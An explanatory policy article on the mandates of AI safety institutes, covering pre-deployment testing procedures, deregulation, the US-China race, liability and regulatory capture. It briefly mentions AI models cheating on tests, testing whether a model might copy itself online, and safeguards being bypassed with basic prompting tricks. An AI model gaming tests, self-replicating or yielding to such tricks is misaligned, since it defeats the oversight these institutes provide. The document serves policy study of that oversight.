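# Mandates for AI safety institutes: keeping safety testing under pressure from competition policy and deregulation

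## What AI safety institutes do and what a mandate decides

An AI safety institute is a public technical body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. All three concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, develop these models. Each institute works under a mandate, the written basis for its tasks, powers, limits, funding, leadership and reporting line.

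Governments wanted safety institutes because the companies knew far more about their models than any ministry did and were doing most of the checking themselves. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Early results added some urgency. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British body was then called, reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It also found that people could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting tricks.

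*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as one type. All three were government bodies that relied on technical experts, dealt with the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and had no regulatory powers. The study describes the founding period, and the American body has since changed its name twice, but the functions the study lists still fit. Testing is the institutes' central function. They also develop methods (the British one released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use), advise governments on what the models can do, write guidance that may become technical standards, and exchange findings with one another.

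The institutes never did equal amounts of this work. By autumn 2024, only the British institute, which had around £100 million in funding, had published substantial test results. The American institute had $10 million, about a dozen staff and detailed plans. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

### One test, from access to release

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from the institute's first year, gives enough detail to follow one such test from start to finish.

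Testing starts with a voluntary agreement in which a developer gives the institute access. The developer can decline to sign, or withdraw access later without legal penalty. Most large developers sign, and all five major American ones had agreements with the US centre by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton argued in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that rigorous testing builds trust in the product. Araujo and colleagues thought that companies cooperate partly because governments could turn to stronger enforcement if they did not, and TechTarget questioned whether "voluntary" means much for a vendor bidding for federal contracts.

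The British institute could not test every model, so it chose by estimated risk, using the computing power that went into training as a rough proxy. Computing power is easy to measure, but the institute conceded that the proxy could miss dangerous systems. Many proposed laws similarly impose duties only above a threshold of computing power, revenue or capability. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can also withhold a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts that in September 2026 the British institute disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to reports the same month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. So a developer's goodwill may not be enough if its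 home government objects. In October the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The kind of access matters as much as access itself. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, testers cannot tell whether it knows the answer. They therefore ask for a version without refusal training, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to train the model further on specific tasks. They also want the developer's own test results, regular conversations with its engineers, and a guarantee that the developer will not log their questions, since a developer who knew the questions could prepare a model for them. The developer may refuse any of these requests and offer only the version it plans to sell. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security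 Testing* reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so they may not do so in every case.

The institute writes its test plan and a draft report before the model arrives, because time is short once it does. Testing then goes up in tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. They include question sets and tasks in which an AI agent must break into a practice computer system.
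- If those show a jump in a dangerous capability, staff spend one to two weeks probing by hand and devising new attacks.
- For the most worrying results, outside experts try to draw out harmful behaviour, and researchers may compare people working with the model against people using ordinary tools such as internet search. This takes several weeks.

The institute called these tiers its "ideal end state", not settled practice. Running them one after another could easily take more than a month, and the developer decides how long the testers get. A developer that refuses to move its launch date may leave testers with little beyond the automated results, and the institute warns against drawing strong claims from those.

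After the test, the institute reports to the developer, ideally early enough to allow changes before launch. The developer may disregard the advice. The institute gives no warranty with its feedback and does not aim to declare a system "safe", because it considers the science too young for that.

The developer alone decides whether to release a model, and may release it even after a bad report. In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a voluntary framework for access and rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A government may still act through powers that do not come from a testing agreement. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*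 (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The arrangement has produced useful results even though developers have many chances to refuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and its findings came out six days after the announcement. But the paper also stresses that the institute has no legal power to compel access. A good record under voluntary agreements is weak evidence that the institute would get access to the model a developer most wanted to withhold.

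### The choices in a mandate

Whoever writes the mandate decides which of those refusals remain open. Ten choices do most of the work.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decision by a minister or president; a statutory footing, meaning an act of the legislature that neither can change alone |
| Risks covered | A short list, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons; any severe risk from advanced models |
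| Firms covered | Volunteers; every developer above a threshold |
| Right of access | By agreement; by legal demand |
| Right to publish | Private report to the developer; selected results; full results apart from secrets |
| Power to delay a release | None; a short pause for testing; approval before sale |
| Host department | Science, trade, a standards agency or a security agency |
| Funding | Annual discretion; a multi-year budget; fees from developers |
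| Head of the body | Serves at the minister's or president's pleasure; fixed term, with removal only for cause |
| Growth and competition | No duty; a duty to weigh them; a duty to promote the industry |

An institute's legal basis and the way its head is appointed determine how easily a government can redirect it. The US centre had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and officials had pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post had reported that the White House was uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A fixed term would have forced someone to state the grounds for removing him, though it would not have settled whether those ties were a problem.

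For the risks covered, a single adjective can change what staff work on:

- The British institute in 2024 chose areas where risks were "both significant and plausible", so staff could test whether a model might copy itself online before any model had done so.
- The US centre must "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", so staff proposing the same test would first have to defend the danger as demonstrable.

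The American phrase comes from the task list on the centre's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's current name. The words "such as" leave some room for topics the phrase doesn't list, and the centre's research blog has covered models that cheat on tests. Still, staff would find it harder to justify funding for speculative work under the American wording.

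A testing body starts to become a regulator when it gains rights of access or powers over release. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, written when Canada was planning its own body, considered both a power to compel access and a requirement for approval before sale, and noted that Canada lacked the legislation for either. The EU's AI Office already has enforcement powers of this kind. In Britain, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the country's safeguards. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a proposed clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

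An institute should not necessarily want such powers. Araujo and colleagues argued that staying out of regulation had kept the first institutes small, quick and clear of political fights, and had made companies easier to work with. They also gave the counterargument that rules may be technically sounder when the people who understand the models help to enforce them. As a compromise, a drafter could give the institute a right to test and leave any decision to delay a release to a separate authority.

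Governments have been reluctant to grant a full right to publish, although it requires little of the state. The British institute publishes a selection of its results and withholds proprietary and security-related material. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for any public transparency about the tests. Governments can also withhold the rules of testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published the voluntary framework it had finalised in August. Some secrecy is necessary, because developers can train their models for a published test. This justifies withholding the questions, and perhaps the methods, but hardly the terms on which a company takes part.

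The choice of host also determines whose priorities come first. Britain put its institute in the science department, Japan in an agency under the economy ministry, and the United States in NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 then gave the leading roles in a new testing scheme to the Treasury and the security agencies, with NIST in a consulting role. The director of the National Security Agency sets the capability threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this leaves nobody outside able to catch errors, and proposes independent assessors. The order provides no new money and relies on existing appropriations.

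On growth, the US centre's task list makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in government and requires it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The staff who represent these companies' interests also lead the tests of them.

### Two pressures on the mandate

Critics of safety testing often conflate two worries about its effect on the market. One is that testing creates a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that makes it harder for new firms to challenge established ones. If a law required a £2 million audit before every release, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice the cost, but a start-up with £10 million in the bank would spend a fifth of it on the audit of its first model.

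Regulatory capture occurs when a public body is steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees. For example, an institute might find a serious weakness in a model but soften its published summary because it needs access to the same company's next model. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, points out that institutes need good relations with the companies to test their models at all. Araujo and colleagues raised capture as a concern but reported no cases of it, and thought public bodies were less exposed to it than industry-led ones.

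Compulsory access would free an institute from depending on companies' goodwill, but it would add to small firms' costs if the duty covered them. Voluntary testing spares small firms those costs but leaves the institute dependent on the large firms' goodwill.

Mandates face political pressure from both deregulation and competition policy. Deregulation aims to reduce the burden that the state places on firms of any size. Competition policy aims to stop powerful firms from shutting out rivals, which may require more rules. Supporters of both will oppose a costly audit for start-ups, but they disagree about a threshold that exempts small developers and binds the largest. Such a threshold addresses much of the competition concern, but deregulators would still object to the burden on the leading firms.

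Voluntary agreements with the five largest developers give a deregulator little to object to, because they impose no requirements. A competition authority, however, might ask whether they give those five firms an early view of how the government tests, and a say in future standards, that other firms don't get. Executive Order 14409 also lets participating developers work with the government to select "trusted partners" for early access to powerful models, and Liu points out that there are no established criteria for choosing them. Publishing criteria would help firms that had been left out, but it would add another rule.

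A new US presidential task force combines the pressures of competition policy and deregulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, among its vice chairs. The task force has 120 days to report on subjects including standards for advanced models and the potential consequences of excessive regulation.

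## The case for putting innovation first

Opponents of strict AI regulation, who rarely claim that the technology is harmless, argue that slowing it down does more harm than people notice and that governments are badly placed to decide what to slow down. The US government has taken this position since January 2025.

The founding document of the innovation-first approach is *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which President Trump signed on his third day back in office. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy. The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute, as the US centre was then called, so officials could have kept or closed it.

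Less than three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Near the end, he added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window, but focus matters". The United States then stayed out of a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed (Associated Press, 2025). Three weeks after the speech, Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed it as a "much-needed paradigm shift" (Richards, 2025).

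In July 2025 the White House turned these ideas into the AI Action Plan, a list of tasks for federal agencies. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the text held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a chapter on removing "red tape" and another on testing frontier models for national security risks. The White House apparently considered the two goals compatible.

Trump's own statements in 2026 were less consistent. In September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, he replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, he told an interviewer that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI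 risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind.

### Delay, and rules written too early

Delaying approval of a useful AI tool can lead to deaths. Suppose a tool would help hospitals prevent 1,200 deaths a year. If a regulator took three months to approve it, about 300 people would die who might have lived. The public would probably never hear of them, whereas a regulator who approved a dangerous product could expect an inquiry. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want. Vance named healthcare among the applications he expected to benefit, and compared AI with the steam engine.

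This is a strong argument against making developers wait for permission, but a much weaker one against the testing that safety institutes have done so far. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the American institute published its pre-deployment evaluation on 18 December. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), a defence of the institute from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives both dates. OpenAI may have adjusted its schedule in private, but the dates show that it didn't wait for the report to be published.

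Testing might even bring some of AI's benefits sooner. The Action Plan described slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck and attributed it partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Brookings likewise argued that customers may avoid AI products if companies rush untrustworthy ones to market. Companies will pay for some testing without a mandate if it wins them customers, as an advocate of light regulation could point out. But a buyer comparing two models needs results from the same test, and each developer would prefer the test on which its own model does best.

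The next premise is that regulators know too little to write good rules in advance. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the Paris speech for choosing "permissionless innovation" over the precautionary principle. The first lets a developer release a product unless someone can show a good reason to stop it, while the second requires the developer to show first that the product is safe enough. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so whether one is released may depend on who carries the burden of proof.

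Early rules can miss their target. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, V3, that Brookings judged comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, whereas GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a 2024 law covering only models with training runs above $100 million would have missed V3.

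But officials' ignorance about AI is a reason to learn more as well as to postpone detailed rules. The Action Plan concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and it calls for funding research and building up the government's ability to run tests. Anyone who thinks officials know too little about AI should therefore be reluctant to close the office where they learn about it.

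### Punishing harm afterwards

Even if the government doesn't set rules in advance, it can still punish companies that cause harm. Fraud, negligence and computer crime are already illegal, whether or not AI is involved. Trump made a version of this argument in his November interview. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump said the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had told the head of one large AI company to get ready to go to prison.

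Liability works reasonably well for ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, customers who lost money can sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to be careful. Liability works less well when the harm is larger than everything the company owns.

Take a developer with $2 billion in assets and a model that has a 1% chance of enabling $50 billion of damage. For $100 million, the developer could add safeguards that cut the chance to 0.1%. (All these numbers are invented.)

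| | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the public | $500 million | $50 million | $450 million |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |

The safeguards cost $100 million and save the public $450 million, so the developer ought to buy them. But because the developer can't lose more than its $2 billion, the safeguards save it only $18 million, and it does better financially by skipping them. On these figures, the safeguards would pay for themselves only if the developer had more than about $11 billion to lose. If courts could trace only half of such disasters to the company responsible, it would need about $22 billion.

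Some of the largest developers have that much to lose, but start-ups don't, so liability least deters the firms that advocates of light regulation most want to spare from advance rules. Prison is a partial answer, because a sentence doesn't depend on a company's assets. But prosecutors would usually have to prove that an executive had broken a particular law, and they may have little to charge if no law covers releasing a dangerous model.

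Mandatory insurance is a better reply. If the law required the developer to insure against the full $50 billion, a well-informed insurer would charge about $500 million without the safeguards and $50 million with them. The developer would buy the safeguards to get the lower premium, and no official would need to decide what the safeguards should be.

I doubt insurers would offer that much cover for a risk with no claims history. If they stopped at $5 billion, the safeguards would save the developer about $63 million in premiums and expected losses, and it would go back to skipping them. Insurers would also need someone to test the model to measure the risk. A duty to insure is also a rule set in advance, although more flexible than a list of required safeguards.

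Another reply is to accept advance rules only where the harm could be catastrophic. The Action Plan includes one such rule, which would require institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences and check their customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The rule addresses a known danger that suppliers know how to screen for, while testers of frontier models often have neither a known danger nor a known way to screen for it. But the example shows that people can put innovation first and still support a binding rule when waiting for the harm would be reckless.

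The administration has also weakened the after-the-fact remedies this premise relies on. The plan ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", and allowed settled cases to be revised. Some of those theories may have been bad, but the government can't easily tell the public to rely on existing law while asking its enforcers to use less of it. *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), proposes keeping the existing remedies and adding standards set in advance, with a market of auditors to check compliance.

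### The race with China

The fear of losing to China now shapes American AI policy more than any other premise. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told CBS, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Action Plan, as extracted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. If that's right, a cautious country doesn't make the world safer by holding back, because a less cautious one will build the most powerful systems instead.

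DeepSeek's success makes it credible that safety rules could slow American AI companies enough for Chinese rivals to catch up. The chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to DeepSeek. The American lead is narrow enough that a few months' delay could matter. However, DeepSeek caught up while the United States had no licensing system for AI models, so American safety rules can't have been the main reason.

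China censors its AI models, so Trump's claim that it "has no guardrails" is wrong as it stands. Ross Douthat, who was interviewing him, replied that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. DeepSeek's models, for example, refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But political censorship isn't safety testing, and the security firm Enkrypt AI found DeepSeek's R1 model more likely than comparable American models to produce dangerous material. Trump's claim is easier to defend if he means that China restricts what models say about politics more tightly than what they might help people build. The evidence for this dates from early 2025 and covers one company.

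How much a safety rule would hurt American firms depends on its form. A test that every model must pass before sale in the United States would apply to Chinese models too, so it wouldn't give Chinese firms an advantage in the American market. It could still hold American firms back in other countries, where their rivals would face no such test. A test that runs alongside a company's own launch preparations would cause little delay in any market.

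The Action Plan also used the AI race as a reason for testing. It said foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with the same dangers as today's American ones. A government that finds out what a model can do in a cyber-attack can prepare its defences before another country has the same capability.

Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 raised a different question, about who would write the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* has "robust regulation". Only the first version would leave room for strict American rules, so it is risky to rely heavily on either. China has proposed a world organisation to set rules for AI, and preparations for it were under way by June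 2026, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

### Bodies that outlast their emergency

Governments tend to set up new bodies in moments of alarm and then keep them, because staff look for further work, firms get used to dealing with them, and closing an office makes enemies. Paul Winfree, who directed budget policy in the first Trump White House, was similarly suspicious of the American institute. In *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, published in National Review in 2024, he argued that it had no lawful basis because Congress had neither created it nor appropriated money for it. He added that large technology companies were now asking Congress to make it permanent.

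Winfree was right that the institute had no statute of its own, but that alone doesn't make it unlawful. A department can usually organise its staff into a new office to do work Congress has already authorised. Winfree needed to show that testing AI models fell outside NIST's existing powers, but he didn't try to. NIST had been testing facial recognition software from willing developers since 2017. He also wrongly called the institute a regulator.

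The charge about money is more serious, because spending funds on something other than their legal purpose would be a violation. Winfree claimed that the institute had taken $10 million from a fund for modernising government technology, and that it "appears" to have benefited from another $337 million meant for rural broadband. But he cited no audit or court ruling, and the larger sum is hard to reconcile with how small the institute still was that autumn.

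Later events partly bear out the worry about growth. The institute survived a change of president, and the Action Plan gave it a part in more than a dozen actions, from evaluating Chinese models for censorship to helping write security standards for data centres. But it gained no power over companies, and the administration that gave it the work was a deregulating one. A legislature that worries about permanent bodies can give one an expiry date, so that it closes unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Winfree instead proposed that Congress reject any bill that put the institute into law, but that would have left it running without the authority he said it lacked.

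### Abolish, confine or serve

People who accept some or all of these premises have drawn three different conclusions about the safety body.

The most drastic option is to abolish the institute. Winfree came closest to proposing this, but he only opposed a statute. Neither Vance's speech nor the January 2025 order nor the Action Plan calls for abolition. I think this is because the premises don't support it. They are mostly objections to binding rules, and voluntary testing involves none.

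The Trump administration confined the body to national security and voluntary standards. This fits Vance's remark that "focus matters", and has also attracted people who worry about severe risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, was "particularly excited" about the plan's section on national security testing (Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*). The administration has been wary of going further. CBS News reported that Trump called off a first signing of his June 2026 order on voluntary testing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

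Otherwise, Trump has relied on the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and a group of AI executives announced an agreement on internal and external reviews, which the headline of Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as self-policing. By early December, the companies had promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Trump calls the agreement morally binding.

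Brookings wanted to keep the body as a service to industry. Companies would bring their models voluntarily, and government experts would measure how well they controlled known risks. This would follow the example of the facial recognition programme, in which NIST ranks products and buyers use the rankings to choose between them. Brookings also wanted Congress to give the body a permanent basis in law and enough money to pay technical staff well. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had already tried to establish and fund the body through an appropriations bill.

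The second and third positions overlap, since Brookings also put national security risks near the top of the list, but they differ on more ordinary faults. If testers found that a popular model often invented legal citations, an institute serving industry would have good reason to publish the result, because law firms would want to know before buying. An institute confined to national security would probably not have run the test.

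## The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, both published proposals for binding federal rules in June 2026. Critics suspect that the two companies want rules because they can bear the cost more easily than their challengers. Economists developed the theory behind this suspicion decades ago, while studying airlines, trucking and oil refineries.

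### Where the theory comes from

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can force people to do things, which no company can, so companies try to use that power. Stigler thought they would usually rather control who enters their market than receive a subsidy, because new firms would soon enter to share the subsidy. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since it was created in 1938.

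Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the country, states set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail freight travelled long distances and trucks were less of a threat. They also set higher limits where the roads were better, which is consistent with trying to protect the roads, though this link was not statistically significant for six-wheel trucks. Both private interests and a sensible public purpose seem to have shaped the limits.

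Stigler's famous sentence claims more than that, and a later essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify the article with the idea.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had earlier reviewed draft regulations for another government body. He was surprised to find that some companies feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they could sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers were shut. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because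 they objected to drinking. They could be sincere, and they didn't need to have met a bootlegger. Regulators also liked the law because it was easy to administer.

The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI by casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) goes further and treats Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as both preacher and bootlegger.

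*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist with experience in several administrations, found that the theory also applies to deregulation. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of testing can use the arguments of people who sincerely worry that delay will keep a useful medical tool from patients.

### How an institute could come to favour large developers

A safety institute that relies on voluntary agreements lacks the aviation board's power to keep start-ups off the market, but large developers could still gain an advantage from the way it works.

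A safety test can favor large developers even if nobody meant it to. Suppose an institute writes a test of cyber risk with help from the largest developers. They all run their models on their own servers, so the test gives credit for monitoring customers' requests and cutting off suspicious accounts. A rival that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, can't do either and scores badly. The rival's model may be more dangerous, but the gap in scores might have been smaller if the test had measured how much damage an attacker could do with each model.

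Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's June proposal. Under it, the US centre would work with developers to measure recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI development), and developers would also supply their own measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, whatever the law says. She accepts that the institute needs the companies' expertise, but she proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and giving the public body the final say over the text.

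Regulators' preference for simple rules could also protect incumbents. Yandle argues that officials prefer one rule for everyone because they want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement cheap and stay out of trouble with legislators. The easiest rule for a small institute to write might be a checklist of what the largest developers already do. Meeting it would cost those developers almost nothing, while others might have to reorganise.

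Staffing creates a conflict of interest that an institute can't completely avoid. Khan observes that the relevant expertise barely exists outside the leading laboratories, so people will move back and forth between them and the institute. A tester who hopes to return to a laboratory has a reason not to offend it. OpenAI proposed temporary tours of duty in government, but Khan found no specific safeguards in its plan, such as a waiting period before a tester joins a company or a rule against testing a former employer's models. If the institute excluded everyone with such ties, it would have few qualified people left to hire.

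If a law made testing compulsory, the cost would also matter. A threshold exempts a start-up while it is small, but Khan compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that the start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier and becomes a serious rival. The cost may still be modest for a company at that stage. For example, a $2 million audit would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

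Stigler's theory can also help explain exemptions for small firms. He noticed that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Small AI developers might similarly win exemptions that a purely technical risk assessment wouldn't justify.

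Finally, buyers can treat a test as an official seal of approval, even if the institute insists that it isn't one. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one that government experts have examined. But an institute that gives priority to the riskiest models may never test a smaller developer's. If public buyers began to require a test, that developer would lose sales because the institute hadn't had time to test its model. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* makes the related point that a company that helps to set a pass mark can influence whether a rival's model meets it.

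Early access to government plans could help the largest companies too. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, cites a New York Times report that the administration briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans for reviewing new models. He infers that it probably left out the rest of the industry. Even if he is right, being briefed on an order gives a company much less influence than drafting it.

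### The dispute of September 2026

These arguments reached a wide audience when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, outside evaluators inside the leading companies and a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September at Georgetown University. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) described his remarks as the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed the idea. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. He said companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express). He later called the combination "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

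Four weeks before the Georgetown event, Ferguson had described competition between developers of large language models as "pretty ferocious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he saw bigger risks in chips, energy and construction. This is compatible with his Georgetown remarks, because a barrier to entry does the most damage in a market where newcomers still have a chance, and the R Street Institute argues that tough competition is what drives incumbents to seek protection. But by the same reasoning, almost any level of competition could count as evidence of a motive, since incumbents with few competitors would want to keep it that way.

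Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that safety rules could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." According to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, he said that the risks were real and that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. He also praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation, two weeks before Trump announced a self-policing agreement with AI companies.

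Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome:

- Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha, which announced in April 2026 that they were combining, offer customers a "sovereign alternative" to OpenAI and Anthropic, in the words that Constellation Research's *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha to form US AI counterweight* quotes. Schwarz Group, a major Aleph Alpha shareholder, committed $600 million in future financing, Fortune (2026) reported.
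- Gomez has warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Governments outside the United States that took his advice might well become his customers.
- In a statement to the US Senate, Gomez asked policymakers to encourage federal agencies to buy AI from newer companies rather than from established technology firms.

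Distrust of the leading American companies is therefore good for Cohere's business, though those companies have much more money at stake. Anthropic had just listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from 1 December. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has ever made an annual profit, and that rules could protect them from Meta, whose open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Amodei and Gomez would both profit if their arguments prevailed, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss only Amodei's for that reason.

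### Two camps with one complaint

People who agree that the largest developers want to write their own rules disagree about what to do instead.

Free-market critics want fewer public rules. Townhall prefers liability to audits because liability grows with the harm a product does, while the cost of an audit is fixed. The R Street Institute wants private organisations to compete to set and enforce standards. It argues that an organisation that vouched for unsafe models would lose its reputation and then its customers, and it cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples.

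Private evaluators of AI can have the same problem as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told AI companies to "stop pretending METR is independent", according to Townhall. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Amodei had named it as the kind of group that should have desks inside AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The same article reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over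 five years.

These ties don't show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. Comparing how METR treats similar faults in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would be a better test. But private governance needs protection against capture too.

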